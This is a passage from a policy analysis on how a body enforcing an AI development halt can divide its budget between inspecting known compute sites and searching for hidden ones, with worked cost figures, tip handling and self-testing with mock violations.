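He rates registries and whistleblowers lower against states than against other violators, so a body should run the calculation separately for each kind. Suppose c for hidden sites is $150 million for a company and $900 million for a state. The second calculation then gives search similar amounts in the two cases, $330 million against the company and $417 million against the state, but it leaves the company a gain of about 3% and the state 19%. A body that needs only moderate confidence about companies could save much of the $330 million, but no plausible split gives high confidence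 about the state.

### A decision procedure

#### At the start of an agreement

The first money should go to known sites until a hidden site becomes equally attractive, which happens at $60 million in the example. Inspectors with access can count chips and put up cameras from the first day, but Scher and Thiergart say most other mechanisms need years of research. Monitoring may therefore be harder at first than later. If c for known sites were $100 million instead of $50 million, known sites would get $189 million and search $311 million in the second calculation.

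The body should next pay for factory records and serial numbers, which show how large a hidden project could be. It should also start an informant program and a team of inspectors on the first day, because they take time to become effective and are useful for both known and hidden sites.

It should pay for a wide search only after that, starting with places that have enough electricity to run a dangerous site. It should spend more on this search in the first year than in later years, because a hidden site found early has had less time to do harm.

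#### In steady state

Once the number of missing chips and the error in that number are both smaller than the number of chips in a dangerous cluster, the body can reduce the wide search to a random sample of regions. It shouldn't announce which ones. The savings should go to the inspectors and to monitoring factories and transport, where new chips could still escape.

If some chips are still unaccounted for, the body should check how old they are before it reallocates money. Old missing chips are a reason to continue the search, but new ones mean that chips are escaping the controls on production or transport. The body should fix those controls first, because otherwise violators will keep replacing the chips that the search finds.

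#### After a credible tip

A tip makes one small part of the search much cheaper, and the model shows how much money it deserves.

Suppose the body thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden project somewhere in the country. It then receives a tip that has a 10% chance of being right and names an area so small that c is $5 million there. The first million dollars it spends on the tip does about 400 times as much good as another million spent on the general search. The body should spend about $30 million on the tip before the general search becomes the better use of money again.

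The body therefore needs a reserve it can spend without asking a committee. Setting aside $60 million, enough for two such tips, would raise the gain of a violator who reacts from 12.4% to 14.0% if no tip ever came. That increase seems modest, and the body can return any unspent money to the general budget near the end of the year.

#### Measurements that should move money

The body can measure c by testing itself. A separate team could set up a few harmless test sites, with the owners' consent, and the searchers would try to find them without knowing where they are. If a search costing $100 million finds 4 out of 20, then

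c = −100 ÷ ln(1 − 0.2) ≈ $450 million

With so few test sites, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, which puts c between roughly $170 million and $1.7 billion. This uncertainty hardly affects the split, since the second calculation gives search about $340 million at the low end of c and $430 million at the high end. The chance of finding a hidden site changes far more, falling from 86% to 22%. The test is therefore most useful for deciding how much confidence the body can claim and whether its total budget is large enough.

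The same kind of test works at known sites, where the team would stage agreed mock violations. If inspectors catch nearly all of these and the searchers find few of the hidden test sites, the next dollar should probably go to search. If inspectors miss many of the mock violations, the body should improve inspections first.

Three other measurements should also change how the budget is divided. If the gap in the chip count grows, a hidden project could be worth more, so the search budget should grow too. The search budget should also grow if algorithms improve faster during a halt. If inspectors are taking longer to reach a site after a lead comes in, the body needs inspectors more than leads.

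#### Signs of a bad split

The clearest warning sign is perfect compliance at known sites while some chips remain unaccounted for. Under the first split in the example, a violator who reacts to the split has only a 1.7% chance of success at a known site, compared with 15.5% at a hidden one, and so would never cheat at a known site. Inspectors would report no violations there year after year, and the body might conclude that its monitoring had solved the problem when it had only moved violations to hidden sites.

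An enforcement body can also spend too much on search. It may pay for impressive surveys while mock violations at known sites go undetected, perhaps because finding a secret site attracts more publicity. Other signs of a poorly divided budget are leads that wait months for an inspector and a split that stays the same every year regardless of the measurements.

The wording of the body's reports can also reveal the problem. According to Baker, the IAEA does not report that a country has no undeclared nuclear facilities if the country hasn't accepted its wider inspection rights. If an AI enforcement body has inspected only known sites and found no violations there, it should likewise report only that, because it has no basis for saying that the country complies.
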